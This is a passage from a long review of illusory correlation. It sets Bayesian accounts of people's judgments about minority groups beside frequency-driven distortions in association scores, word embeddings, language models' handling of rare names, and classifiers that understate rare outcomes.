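In the simulations, the smaller group's score stays closer to a default value because the program has seen fewer acts by its members. Most psychologists regarded the same tendency in people as an error. Costello and Watts argue that someone who reads the 39 statements and concludes that bad behaviour is more likely in the minority is drawing the inference that probability theory requires.

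### From a sample to a population

Whether the judgment is a mistake depends on which question the reader is answering. If the question is what share of the statements about the minority described bad acts, the answer is 4/13, the same as for the majority. If the question is what share of the minority's acts in general are bad, the statements are only a sample, and the minority's smaller sample is weaker evidence than the majority's larger one.

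Suppose you meet two members of one group and twenty of another, and none of them is left-handed. If a quarter of each group were left-handed, you would have a 56% chance of meeting no left-handers among the two people but only a 0.3% chance among the twenty. So it would be reasonable to expect a higher share of left-handers in the first group, even though the observed share is zero in both samples.

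Laplace's rule of succession gives a precise estimate for such cases. If something happened K times in N cases, and you know nothing else about it, the probability that it happens in the next case is

(K + 1) / (N + 2)

"Nothing else" means a uniform prior, in which every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before the first case. To derive the formula, imagine that a ball lands at random on a line of length 1, and that its distance from the left end is the unknown rate. N more balls then land at random, and each one to the left of the first ball counts as an event. If there are K events, the N + 1 balls divide the line into N + 2 gaps, and K + 1 of those gaps lie to the left of the first ball. If only the order of the balls is known, the next ball is equally likely to land in any gap, so the probability that it counts as an event is (K + 1)/(N + 2).

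Costello and Watts also demonstrated the rule with a simulation. Their program repeatedly picked a rate at random, drew a sample from a population with that rate, and recorded both. Among samples in which a quarter of the items were events, the average population rate was 0.28 for samples of 16, 0.30 for samples of 8 and 0.33 for samples of 4.

For the bad acts in Hamilton and Gifford's first experiment, the rule gives 9/28, or 0.321, for the majority and 5/15, or 0.333, for the minority. The minority's estimate is higher, as it was in participants' answers, but only by 0.012. Participants' answers differed by 0.10, about eight times as much.

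Oddly, the rule can lead a reasoner to infer an association from a perfectly typical sample of a population that has none. For example, 20% of a population might belong to a minority, and 25% of each group might have some rare feature. The most likely sample of 20 people then contains 16 from the majority, four of them with the feature, and four from the minority, one of them with the feature. From this sample, the rule gives estimated rates of 0.28 for the majority and 0.33 for the minority. Costello and Watts reply that there is no contradiction, because a different population may still be a more likely source of that sample.

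They also accept that the rule does not apply to questions about the sample itself. This limits their defence, since many experiments ask such questions. The Barcelona study, for instance, asked how many of the sentences about each district had described bad behaviour. A student who remembered all 13 sentences about the smaller district had no reason to answer anything but four. But a student who remembered only three could reasonably use the rule to guess about the other ten, because those three were a sample of the list.

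### Adding forgetting to the rule

Costello and Watts use forgetting to explain why people's estimates for the two groups differ by more than the rule implies. In a second simulation, the reader forgets each statement with the same probability, whichever group it describes, and applies the rule to the statements that remain. At a forgetting rate of 0.8, the reader keeps on average about five majority statements and two or three minority ones. With so few statements, the rule moves the estimates closer to one half. The simulated estimates of the share of good acts are 0.64 for the majority and 0.60 for the minority, compared with 0.66 and 0.56 in people's answers.

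This agreement is weak evidence. Costello and Watts chose the rate of 0.8 to illustrate approximate agreement with Hamilton and Gifford's results, and a different rate, 0.6, for the experiment with four groups. They had no independent measure of how much the readers in either experiment forgot. An adjustable number usually improves a model's fit even if the model is wrong. A proper test would measure each reader's forgetting first and then use that measurement to predict the reader's judgments.

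Adjusting the forgetting rate can close only part of the gap. The simulated difference is about 0.04, and no other rate makes it noticeably larger. If readers forget less, their samples are too big for the default to matter much, and if they forget more, both estimates end up near one half.

The simulation does better with the four groups, where the smallest had two good acts and no bad ones. The rule alone puts that group's share of good acts at 0.75, well above the others. With forgetting, the estimates from the largest group to the smallest are 0.63, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.61, while people's answers implied 0.62, 0.53, 0.53 and 0.62. With one adjustable number, the simulation reproduces the dip for the two middle groups, but the dip in people's answers was deeper.

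People may also rely on a default more than they should. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), a research review, reports that people usually adjust their causal judgments in the right direction when the evidence changes, but by too little. Costello and Watts add that averaging over many people can also push results towards the middle, and call for tests on individual answers.

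They also mention that the effect does not occur when people see the counts in a finished table. The rule applies to both a table and a series of statements, but a difference of 0.012 would be too small for an ordinary experiment to detect. Most of the effect must therefore come from how people remember or combine the separate statements, not from the inference that the rule justifies.

Costello and Watts do not suppose that readers add 1 and 2 to their counts. They suggest that random noise could have the same result. If a person misreads each remembered act as its opposite with probability d, the estimated share becomes

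(1 − 2d) × K/N + d

which equals the rule's answer when d = 1/(N + 2). For the 39 statements, that means misreading one majority act in 28 and one minority act in 15. If the error rate were the same for both groups, the two estimates would be equal. The proposal therefore needs a reason why people would misread the minority's acts almost twice as often.

### Judgments the rule cannot produce

Bott, Kellen and Klauer replied in *Normative Accounts of Illusory Correlations* (2021), objecting to both the theory and its fit to the data. They first point out that the best estimate depends on the penalty for being wrong. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, a reader should report the mean of the plausible rates, which the rule gives. If it grows in proportion to the error, the reader should report the median, and if only an exactly correct answer counts, the single most probable rate.

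With a uniform prior, the median rate of bad acts is about 0.317 for the majority and 0.326 for the minority. The most probable rate is 0.308 for both groups, which is the share of bad acts in the statements about each group. The same evidence and prior can therefore support a small association or none, depending on which estimate is reported. Costello and Watts's simulation cannot show which estimate is correct, because averaging the rates already treats the mean as the correct one.

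The rule also minimises the average error only across many groups whose true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. For a single group with 13 cases, Bott and colleagues calculate that the plain share in the sample has a smaller expected squared error than the rule's estimate if the true rate is below about 14% or above about 86%. Much of the behaviour that matters most in real prejudice, such as violent crime, is far rarer than 14%.

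A second problem for the rule is that people sometimes reverse a real association. In Bott's Town X, 12 of group A's 18 acts and all six of group B's were good. The rule gives 13/20, or 0.65, for A and 7/8, or 0.875, for B, but people's guesses favoured A. Adding random forgetting to the rule does not explain this reversal, because it moves both estimates towards one half but leaves B's above A's at every rate of forgetting.

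The same conflict appeared in an experiment by Bott and Thorsten Meiser, in which people watched two company shares before trading them. At one time of day, the first share had gained on 15 of 24 occasions and the second on 8 of 10. Under the rule, the chance of a gain is 0.62 for the first and 0.75 for the second. People estimated it at 0.55 and 0.47, and chose the first share in 61% of their trades, although they were trying to maximise their gains.

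A third problem is that a pull towards one half can bring an estimate close to one half but never past it. The estimate of 0.47 did go past it, since people thought the second share more likely to lose even though it had gained far more often than it lost. Bott, Kellen and Klauer collected 49 sets of published results, and in 27 of them people's average estimate for the smaller group was on the wrong side of one half. In Hamilton and Gifford's second experiment, for example, two thirds of the minority's acts were bad, but readers' estimates implied that only 45% were.

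Some of these reversals may come from how researchers asked the question. The Barcelona study, for example, asked people for numbers of bad acts, which can inflate the smaller group's share. The share-trading result is harder to explain this way, because people estimated probabilities directly and had already favoured the same share in their trades.

### A Bayesian model that uses only the totals

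Bott, Kellen and Klauer propose a different model, the Bayesian Marginal Model, which Klauer had sketched in 2015. It assumes that the reader knows how many acts belong to each group and how many acts are good or bad, but does not use information about which group each good or bad act belongs to. The reader considers every table of counts that fits those totals and weights each one by how plausible it seemed beforehand.

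In Town X, the totals are 18 acts by A and 6 by B, with 18 good acts and 6 bad ones. Seven tables fit them:

| A good | A bad | B good | B bad | Phi | Weight, flat prior | Weight, stronger prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 | −0.33 | 14% | 11% |
| 13 | 5 | 5 | 1 | −0.11 | 14% | 22% |
| 14 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.11 | 14% | 26% |
| 15 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.33 | 14% | 22% |
| 16 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.56 | 14% | 13% |
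| 17 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.78 | 14% | 5% |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1.00 | 14% | 1% |

The first row shows what people saw. It has the most negative association that these totals allow, but five of the seven tables have a positive association, so someone who knew only the totals would have good reason to bet that A was the better group.

The prior works like imaginary cases that the reader has already seen. A flat prior has one case in each of the four cells and makes all seven tables equally likely. The stronger prior in the last column has three cases in each cell and favours tables with a weak association, but still gives two thirds of the weight to those with a positive association.

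For each table, the model then adds the imaginary cases to the counts and calculates a distribution of plausible rates for each group. It combines the seven distributions according to their weights. With the flat prior, the average estimated rates of good behaviour are 0.80 for A and 0.50 for B. With the stronger prior, they are 0.72 and 0.57. Both pairs of estimates reverse the real association, as people's judgments did.

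The same calculation applies to Hamilton and Gifford's 39 statements. Thirteen different tables would give the same totals, and eight of them show a positive association. The figures below are shares of good acts.

| | Majority | Minority | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the statements | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Readers' answers | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Rule of succession | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Rule with 80% forgetting | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
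| Totals only, flat prior | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Totals only, stronger prior | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.11 |

Unlike the rule, the marginal model can produce a difference as large as the one in readers' answers. But it does so only with a suitable prior, and choosing that prior after seeing the answers is open to the same objection as choosing a forgetting rate.

### How well the marginal model fits

Bott's thesis reports that the model captured the main patterns in 43 published experimental conditions, including the reversals of real associations and the estimates on the wrong side of one half. The collection of 49 consists of these 43 and six older results.

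This fit is a less demanding test of the model than it sounds. The collection included only conditions with a reliable illusory correlation, so the fit cannot show whether the model also predicts the effect where none occurs. Bott, Kellen and Klauer also adjusted the strength of the prior separately for each condition, with only two average estimates to fit each time. They required the fitted model to reproduce reversals and wrong-side estimates wherever it could.

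However, they gave a generalised rule of succession the same freedom to adjust its prior, and it still could not produce estimates beyond one half. The comparison therefore counts against the rule, even if it is a lenient test of the marginal model.

To produce the wrong-side estimates, the model also needs a prior that favors lopsided tables, in which a few cells hold most of the cases. A flat prior, or a stronger one that treats the four cells alike, cannot move the average estimate for the smaller group past one half. It is not obvious why people would expect lopsided tables for two groups they have never heard of.

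A prediction about individual answers provides better evidence. Under the marginal model, a bad act that does not belong to A must belong to B, so people who give one group a higher estimate should give the other a lower one. The rule estimates each group separately, so it predicts no such link. Differences in forgetting would produce a positive link, because forgetful people's estimates for both groups would be closer to one half. Bott, Kellen and Klauer found the negative link in data from earlier experiments. For each ten points more that people gave the larger group, their estimate for the smaller one was about 2.5 points lower.

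### Why ignore pairs that are in plain view?

The two models differ only in whether the reader uses the pairs or just the totals. If a reader in Town X used the flat prior but counted all four cells, the marginal model's method would give exactly 0.65 and 0.875, the same answers as the rule of succession.

Bott, Kellen and Klauer agree that a reasoner who has seen the pairs should use them, but they describe the judgment as bounded rationality, meaning reasoning that is sound within the limits of a person's memory and time. Remembering that someone in group A returned a lost wallet requires linking a group to a behavior, and people can hold only a limited number of such links. Outside the laboratory, they may also learn the two totals at different times and never see the pairs.

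This defence works well for someone who has forgotten the pairs, but less well for someone who still remembers some of them. If a reader of the Town X statements can recall even two or three of B's good acts, those acts are evidence about B, and a sound method would combine them with the totals, which the marginal model cannot do.

*Lack of group-to-individual generalizability in pseudocontingencies* (Kaan, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) models a belief about an association as a weighted combination of the real contingency and the one that the totals suggest. A weight of 0 means that a person relies entirely on the pairs, and a weight of 1 means relying entirely on the totals. The paper applies this model to earlier experiments in which psychology students learned about foods that were healthy or unhealthy and tasty or not. In two conditions, the totals suggested one relationship between health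 and taste while the pairs showed the opposite.

When all students in a condition shared one weight, the best values were 0.92 and 0.86, which suggests that the students almost ignored the pairs. When each student had a separate weight, the median was 0.64 in both conditions. Many students still had weights close to 1, but others relied partly or mainly on the pairs. Averages can therefore make people seem more uniformly dependent on totals than they are.

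The individual weights predicted the average beliefs in a second experiment less well than the single weight did, so some of the variation between students may be noise. Kaan and colleagues also tried a model in which people use all four cells but give them unequal importance. It fitted about as well as their own model, but with four adjustable numbers instead of one. Their data therefore do not show whether people who seem to judge by totals are actually weighting the pairs badly.

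### The choice of default

Costello and Watts's rule produces a difference between the groups because its default is one half. For any default rate c that counts as much as m cases, the estimate is

(K + m × c) / (N + m)

The rule of succession sets the default, c, to 0.5 and m to 2. As with the delta rule's starting score, the majority and minority get different estimates from the same share of bad acts unless the default equals that share. In the 39 statements, the share is 0.308 in each group and in the two combined (12/39). If a reader expects bad acts to be rare and uses a default of 0.05 with m still at 2, the bias reverses, and the estimates are 0.29 for the majority and 0.27 for the minority.

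Changing the strength of the default, m, does not make the difference between the groups large enough either. With c at one half, the difference never exceeds about 0.033, a third of what readers reported.

A reader with only 13 statements about the minority has good reason to prefer the pooled rate, because the 26 statements about the majority are also evidence about how people in this setting behave. The rule instead treats information about one group as irrelevant to the other. The drawback of pooling is that it makes a small group look more like the large one even when the two differ. But when the observed rates are equal, pooling doesn't create a difference between the groups.

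A uniform prior also fits poorly with what people know about each other. It makes a group that behaves badly 90% of the time as plausible as one that does so 10% of the time. After one rude encounter with a member of an unfamiliar group, the chance that the next member will be rude becomes two thirds. Costello and Watts count this strong response to a single case in the rule's favour because it fits the one-shot experiments, but it is at least as good a reason to doubt the prior.

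They accept that the pull towards one half may disappear if people expect a rate near 0 or 1, as with the risk of death from some cause. They also argue that people tend to pay attention to features whose frequency is uncertain, so a rate near one half is a fair guess for any feature that someone has singled out. This argument might justify the uniform prior for an unknown symbol on a coin, but it is harder to apply to bad behaviour. Their account of prejudice assumes that bad behaviour is rarer than good behaviour, and a reader who knows this has information that the uniform prior leaves out.

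The marginal model similarly depends on its prior. Bott, Kellen and Klauer show that the model's illusory correlation shrinks and can vanish if the reader firmly expects good acts to outnumber bad ones by the ratio that actually appears. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* describes illusory correlation as not necessarily irrational and lists both models among the Bayesian accounts of it. The mathematics supports no stronger conclusion, because whether the judgment is a mistake depends on the prior, the penalty for errors and what the reader could remember.

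### Estimates and the treatment of people

If the uniform prior is right and a reader makes no mistakes, the estimated rate of bad behaviour is 0.321 for the majority and 0.333 for the minority. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the probability that the minority behaves worse than the majority is only about 52 or 53%. For both groups, the best prediction is that the next act will be good.

A decision rule can turn this tiny difference in estimates into a large difference in outcomes. An employer who always hired from the group with the better estimate would reject every minority applicant over a difference of about one percentage point.

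Costello and Watts do not defend such a policy. They write that the rule "does not provide any justification for persistence in such judgement". Someone who understands why a small sample produced the difference should look for more evidence about the minority. To support the link between sample size and prejudice, they cite a 2006 meta-analysis by Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp, in which 94% of 515 studies found less prejudice where groups had more contact. Larger samples would produce this pattern, but so would friendship, or a tendency for prejudiced people to avoid contact.

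Costello and Watts define rationality here as giving the answers with the smallest error. They note that a full analysis of what to do would also have to consider the harm from a wrong judgment and the resources needed to gather more evidence, which they leave to future work. When the judgment is about hiring or policing, much of the harm from an error falls on the person judged, who had no part in choosing the sample.

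## Association scores that overstate rare pairs

The rule of succession moves an estimate from a small sample towards one half. Many scores used to find associations in databases make no such correction, so a single coincidence between two rare things can outrank an association between common things that is supported by hundreds of cases. These scores are the closest machine equivalent of paired distinctiveness.

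### Observed and expected coincidences

If two features are unrelated, the number of records that contain both should be about

expected count = (records with the first × records with the second) / all records

Data miners divide the observed count by the expected count and call the result lift. They use it, for example, to find products that shoppers buy together. A lift of 1 means no association, and a lift of 3 means that the features occur together three times as often as chance predicts. Linguists usually take the logarithm of the same ratio and call it pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

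PMI = log₂(observed count / expected count)

Suppose a database has 10,000 records. Two features occur in 10 records each, and one record has both. The expected count is 0.01, so the lift is 100 and the PMI is about 6.6. Two other features occur in 1,000 records each and occur together in 300. Their expected count is 100, so the lift is 3 and the PMI is about 1.6. The rare pair scores far higher, although one data-entry mistake could have produced it.

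Even if the two common features had always occurred together, their lift would have been only 10. That is the maximum for a feature found in one record in ten, while lift can reach 1,000 for a feature found in one record in a thousand. *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information* (Williams, 2022) illustrates this with old data on smallpox from Sheffield. About 12% of the people were unvaccinated. Half of them died, compared with 5% of the vaccinated, and the PMI between being unvaccinated and dying was 2.3. With the same death rate in each group, the PMI would have been only 0.87 if half of the people had been unvaccinated.

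The problem gets worse when a program checks many pairs. An insurer might have 10,000 claims from 1,000 small groups of customers, ten from each group, and the claims might fall into 1,000 rare kinds, ten of each kind. That makes a million possible pairs of group and kind. If groups and kinds are unrelated, each pair has about a 1% chance of appearing in at least one claim, so about 10,000 pairs should appear by chance. Every pair that appears has a lift of at least 100. A program that treated high lift as a warning sign would therefore flag every group of customers for at least one kind of claim.

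The overstatement comes from looking only at the pairs that coincided. Across all the insurer's pairs, lift is not too high on average, because about 99% never coincide and have a lift of zero, which balances the 1% with a lift of 100 or more. Wagner, Viswanath and Kulkarni describe a similar problem with text in *Probability Estimation in the Rare-Events Regime*. When there are about as many possible words as observations, raw proportions tend to overestimate the probability of the words that appeared.

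### Detectives and readers

In 1985 Horace Barlow compared the cortex to a detective who notices suspicious coincidences. He argued that the events have to be rare and, in a passage that Williams quotes, that "if they are rare enough, even a single occurrence is significant". This is reasonable for a detective who had one particular pair in mind beforehand, since two unrelated features like the rare ones above have only a 1% chance of coinciding, but much less so for someone who notices whichever of a million possible coincidences turns up. The one-shot experiments, in which people paid extra attention to a single odd act by a member of a minority, look more like the second case.

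However, lift and PMI do not reproduce the result of Hamilton and Gifford's experiment. In the 39 statements, the expected number of undesirable minority acts is 13 × 12 / 39 = 4, the same number that readers saw. Every cell of the table has a lift of 1 and a PMI of zero, so a program using either score would find no association. In the experiment with four groups, the smallest group had no undesirable acts, so its lift for bad behaviour would be zero, the lowest possible, yet people rated it about the same as the largest group. The scores overstate chance departures from the expected counts, while people show a bias even when there is no departure. Williams relates PMI to Barlow's detective but does not mention illusory correlation.

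*Corpus-based estimates of word association predict biases in judgment* (Paperno, Marelli and colleagues, 2014) comes closest to testing this directly on people. In three experimental settings, people judged how likely words were to occur together, and association scores calculated from large collections of text predicted the biases in their answers. The paper connects word association with what philosophers call confirmation, the degree to which one fact makes another more probable. People may therefore confuse how often two words occur together with how much more often they do so than chance predicts, which would lead them to overrate pairs of rare words that usually appear together.

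Meaning also affects which words people think belong together, as it did in the Chapmans' experiments. In an example from *Lexical Co-occurrence, Statistical Significance, and Word Association* (2010), people rated "dirt" as closer to "filth" (6.1) than to "grime" (5.4). All the co-occurrence scores the paper examined gave the opposite order.

### Correcting for small counts

Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, showed that a standard test, Pearson's chi-squared, can badly overstate associations between rare words. Dunning looked for words that occurred next to each other unusually often in about 31,800 words of text from a Swiss bank. Eighteen pairs tied for the highest score, 31,777, and 17 of them had occurred only once. They included "poultry farms" and a misspelling, "sees posibilities". "The swiss", which had occurred 110 times, scored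 only 525. The test relies on an approximation that fails for small counts, and 2,682 of the 2,693 pairs were too rare for it.

Dunning recommended a likelihood ratio test, which compares how well the data fit two assumptions: that the words are independent, and that they are not. For a two-by-two table, the statistic is

G² = 2 × sum over the four cells of observed × ln(observed / expected)

The logarithm in each cell is its PMI in different units, but the formula multiplies it by the number of cases, so a single chance co-occurrence adds little to the score. "The swiss" scored highest, at 271, followed by "can be" and "previous year". Pairs like "poultry farms" score about 23, too low for Dunning's list of the strongest pairs.

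In the example with 10,000 records, G² is about 7 for the rare pair and 360 for the common one. Chi-squared is 98 for the rare pair, which implies that the coincidence had a probability of less than one in a billion billion. The true probability is about 1%, and G² implies 0.6%. Dunning's test spread to many other uses, and *Surprise and Coincidence* (Dunning, 2008) mentions music recommendations and insurance risk. Moore's *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events* notes that the test's use remained controversial and compares it with Fisher's exact test, which calculates such probabilities exactly.

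G² measures the strength of the evidence for an association rather than the strength of the association itself. Two common features that coincide 130 times, when chance predicts 100, score about 10. They rank above the rare pair even though their association is slight.

Another correction keeps the ratio but shrinks it when there are few data. DuMouchel (1999), in *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables*, developed one for reports of harmful drug reactions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives about two million reports a year of possible harm from products. A table of every drug against every reaction has millions of cells, most with a count of 0 or 1. DuMouchel's method assumes that most drug-reaction pairs are unrelated and a few are strongly related, and it estimates the details from the table itself.

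A simpler version adds one imaginary case to both the observed and the expected count:

shrunken lift = (observed + 1) / (expected + 1)

| Score | Rare pair (1 observed, 0.01 expected) | Common pair (300 observed, 100 expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | 100 | 3 |
| PMI | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| Chi-squared | 98 | 494 |
| G² | 7 | 360 |
| Shrunken lift | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The default here is a lift of 1, or no association, so scarce data can't create a difference between groups the way it can with a default rate of one half. The corrected scores can still reveal real dangers. If the rare pair occurred together three times instead of once, its shrunken lift would rise to about 4. The insurer could use DuMouchel's method too, since the software package *openEBGM* implements it and can search any database for two items that occur together.

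### Gender in word vectors

Word vectors, or word embeddings, are lists of numbers that a program learns from text to represent words. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015), in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, explain that skip-gram, the method behind the program word2vec, in effect compresses a table of PMI scores. They call the bias towards rare words the "Achilles' heel" of PMI. In a PMI table, a word's strongest associates are often extremely rare words that happened to appear near it once.

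Skip-gram reduces this problem by giving rare pairs less influence during training and by smoothing the word counts. Smoothing raises each neighbouring word's count to the power of 0.75, so a word 100 times as common as another is treated as only about 32 times as common. When Levy and colleagues applied the same smoothing directly to PMI, performance rose by more than three points per task on average. If one feature in each example pair were a neighbouring word, smoothing would narrow the gap between the two PMI scores from about 5.1 to 3.4, so some of the bias would remain.

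Researchers use word vectors to measure stereotypes in text. A common measure of gender bias takes a word's average similarity to female words, such as "she" and "woman", and subtracts its average similarity to male ones. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, tested this measure on English Wikipedia after shuffling all the words at random, which keeps each word's frequency but destroys any real association. Skip-gram and GloVe, two methods of making word vectors, both still linked frequent words with men, and GloVe also linked rare words with women.

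"He" occurs 11.8 million times in this text and "she" 3.5 million times. GloVe therefore associated frequent words with "he" and rare words with "she", as people do when they form a pseudocontingency. Valentini and colleagues also measured bias by subtracting a word's PMI with male words from its PMI with female words, and these scores did not clearly depend on the word's frequency. The word's own frequency cancels out in the subtraction, although scores for rare words are still noisier.

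A companion study by Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, reversed which pronoun was rare by removing sentences containing "he" until it was much rarer than "she". In GloVe, frequent words then moved towards "she" and rare words towards "he". When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess". Words' measured associations with "African" and "European", and with "rich" and "poor", shifted similarly.

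This is the closest match between a machine's errors and the frequency-based illusory correlation, but the other methods did not show the full pattern. With FastText, for example, every word looked female once "he" was rare enough. The cause may also differ from the one in people. Word vectors record how frequent a word is as well as how it is used, so words can look alike just because they are similarly frequent. No part of the training calculates an association from totals.

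### Rare names in language models

Newer language models compute a new vector for a word each time it appears, based on the sentence it is in. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, studied 3,757 American first names in four such models. The typical white man's name appeared about 28,000 times in Wikipedia, and the typical Black woman's name about 1,600 times.

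Among names common in minority groups, the rarer ones were closer to unpleasant words in BERT, a Google model from 2018. The rank correlation between frequency and pleasantness was 0.49. With a shorter list of pleasant and unpleasant words, it was −0.02, so the apparent link between rarity and a bad reputation depended on the choice of words. In the other three models, the correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.23. BERT's stereotype linking women with family rather than career was stronger for the more common female names.

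In all four models, rare names also had vectors that changed less from one sentence to another. Wolfe and Caliskan attributed this to overfitting, meaning the models had learned too much from the few sentences in which each rare name appeared. They also compared it with a brain-imaging study in which people saw faces of another race as more alike than faces of their own. That comparison concerns failing to tell individuals apart, which is a different error from falsely linking a group to a trait. Part of the evidence for overfitting was a second measurement, of how far a name's vector changes between layers of a model. Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reported a coding error in that measurement. After correction, it showed no significant relation to frequency.

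Recent models still process names unequally. They use tokenizers to divide text into pieces called tokens, and a common name may be one token while a rare one takes several. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) examined 12 tokenizers. Among 7,469 relatively common names, 64.8% of those associated with white men were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 12.1% of those associated with Black women. Nayeem and Rafiei still found differences by race and gender after accounting for a name's frequency and length.

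Nayeem and Rafiei also compared single-token names with similar names that took two or three tokens. The two kinds of name differed in how strongly the models internally associated them with words such as "excellent" in descriptions of applicants. Because the names in each pair were about equally frequent, this comparison can't show the effect of rarity itself.

*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) reports a simpler effect of popularity. Six models chose between two first names to fill a blank in a sentence, giving 300,000 responses in total. They tended to choose popular names, although popularity mattered less than gender or age and more than race. This preference could arise without any negative association with rare names, because models are trained to predict text and common names are more likely to appear in it.

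The clearest effect of rarity in current models is lower accuracy. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026), large language models guessed people's nationality from their names better than older programs did, but they did worse on nationalities that were rare in the data. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) compares language models with a standard statistical method for inferring ethnicity from surnames and places of residence. The language models did better at every level of surname frequency, but their advantage was larger for common surnames than for rare ones. These errors concern who belongs to a group, and they don't show that the models attribute rare or bad behaviour to its members.

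## Trained classifiers that understate rare outcomes

A classifier has to predict an outcome for each case, and it tends to predict rare outcomes less often than they occur. Cunningham and Delany contrast this with people, who tend to overstate a minority's rare outcomes. In their account, the only error that people and classifiers share is linking the majority too strongly with the common outcome.

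Hamilton and Gifford's readers overestimated the share of bad acts in both groups, but more so in the minority. The figures suggest a slightly different contrast, in which the readers' estimates moved towards one half while the classifiers' predictions move away from it.

### Underfitting and the underestimation score

A model underfits when it is too simple to capture the real patterns in its data. It overfits when it is so flexible that it also learns chance patterns in its training data, which makes it do worse on new cases. Regularisation prevents overfitting by keeping a model simple, for instance by limiting the number of branches in a decision tree or the size of the weights in a neural network. Cunningham and Delany argue that too much regularisation causes underestimation, because a simple model misses the few cases in which members of a small group have a rare outcome.

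They measure the error with an underestimation score:

score = share of the group predicted to have the outcome / share that actually has it

A score of 1 means that the classifier predicts the outcome as often as it occurs, though not necessarily for the right people. A score below 1 means that the classifier underestimates how often the outcome occurs.

Cunningham and Delany ran one of their tests on census records of 48,842 people, a standard dataset in fairness research. Women made up a third of the records, and 11% of them earned more than $50,000, compared with 30% of the men. The researchers trained two classifiers with gradient boosting, a method that starts from the overall rate and corrects it with a series of small decision trees. A model with 50 trees was 86% accurate and one with five trees was 85% accurate, so a developer who checked only accuracy would see little difference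 between them. But the five-tree model predicted a high income for only 6% of the women, a score of about 0.55. The 50-tree model also underestimated the women's rate of high incomes, but by less.

Their second test used records of 7,214 defendants. White defendants were the smaller group, and 39% of them reoffended, compared with 48% of the others. A decision tree with 30 end points predicted new cases better than one with 1,349, but it underestimated reoffending more, especially among white defendants. Who is harmed by such an error depends on whether the understated outcome is good or bad for the person. A court relying on these predictions would think white defendants safer than they were, which favours them. A lender relying on the income predictions would turn down women who could afford a loan.

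### How a yes-or-no prediction loses the rare outcome

A classifier can understate rare outcomes without any mistake in learning. With the 39 statements, a classifier that knows only a person's group and predicts the more likely outcome predicts a good act every time. Its underestimation score for bad acts is zero for both groups, so it creates no illusory correlation.

When the groups really differ, the same rule can erase the difference or exaggerate it. If the majority had 20 good acts and 6 bad ones, and the minority had 7 good and 6 bad, the classifier would predict only good acts for both groups. Its predictions would have a Δp of 0, although the true Δp is 0.23. If one of the minority's good acts were bad instead, the classifier would predict a bad act for every member of the minority. The Δp in its predictions would then be 1, although the true Δp would be 0.31.

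More information about each case makes the predictions less extreme. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) derived a formula for the most accurate possible classifier when the clues follow bell curves. The table gives the formula's results for the standard statements, in which 31% of acts are bad. The strength of a clue is the difference between its averages for good and bad acts, in standard deviations.

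| Strength of the clue | Acts predicted to be bad |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 28% |

Leino and colleagues point out that any attempt to remove this kind of bias makes predictions less accurate. Underfitting is therefore not the only cause of underestimation, but it worsens the problem by weakening the clues a model can use.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the income result would occur without underfitting. With a clue of strength 2 for both sexes, the most accurate classifier would predict a high income for about 7% of women and 27% of men, when the true figures are 11% and 30%. The gap between the sexes would hardly change, at 20 percentage points instead of 19, but men would be 3.8 times as likely as women to be predicted a high income, when they are actually 2.7 times as likely to have one. Whether the classifier exaggerates the association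 therefore depends on whether one measures it by the difference or the ratio.

The underestimation occurs when the classifier turns a probability into a yes or a no. The estimated probabilities of a high income could still average exactly 11% for women, so someone who used the probabilities directly would see no underestimation.

### A test with no real association

Cunningham and Delany also added an invented group to two small datasets, one about students' knowledge and one about wholesale customers. The group made up 15% of the cases with the rarer outcome and 30% of the others, so its members really were less likely to have that outcome. They ran seven common classifiers, mostly with default settings. Nearest neighbours, naive Bayes, logistic regression and a neural network all underestimated how often the rarer outcome occurred, and more so in the invented group.

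None of the three methods that use decision trees underestimated in this test, and some slightly overestimated. Cunningham and Delany warn against concluding that such methods are safe. The models that underestimated women's incomes and white defendants' reoffending also used trees.

In another version, the invented group made up 30% of the cases with each outcome. This is the closest machine equivalent of Hamilton and Gifford's experiment, because one group is smaller, one outcome is rarer, and group and outcome are unrelated. Strong regularisation made a neural network underestimate the rarer outcome, but by about the same proportion in the small group as overall, so the network did not produce the false association that people do. This evidence is limited because it comes from one kind of network and two datasets of about 400 cases each.

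### Exaggerating a real association

Bias amplification occurs when a group and an outcome are more strongly associated in a model's predictions than in its training data. Chapman's definition of illusory correlation includes exaggerating a real correlation, so it would apply to a person who made the same judgments.

In the best-known example, *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a system to label the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training photographs of cooking, but in only 16% of the system's predictions. Across 212 activities, the share of the gender more common in the training data was on average 5 percentage points higher in the predictions. The increase appeared in fewer than half of the activities, but it was larger where the training data were already lopsided. In a second task, object recognition,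 the average increase was 3.6 points.

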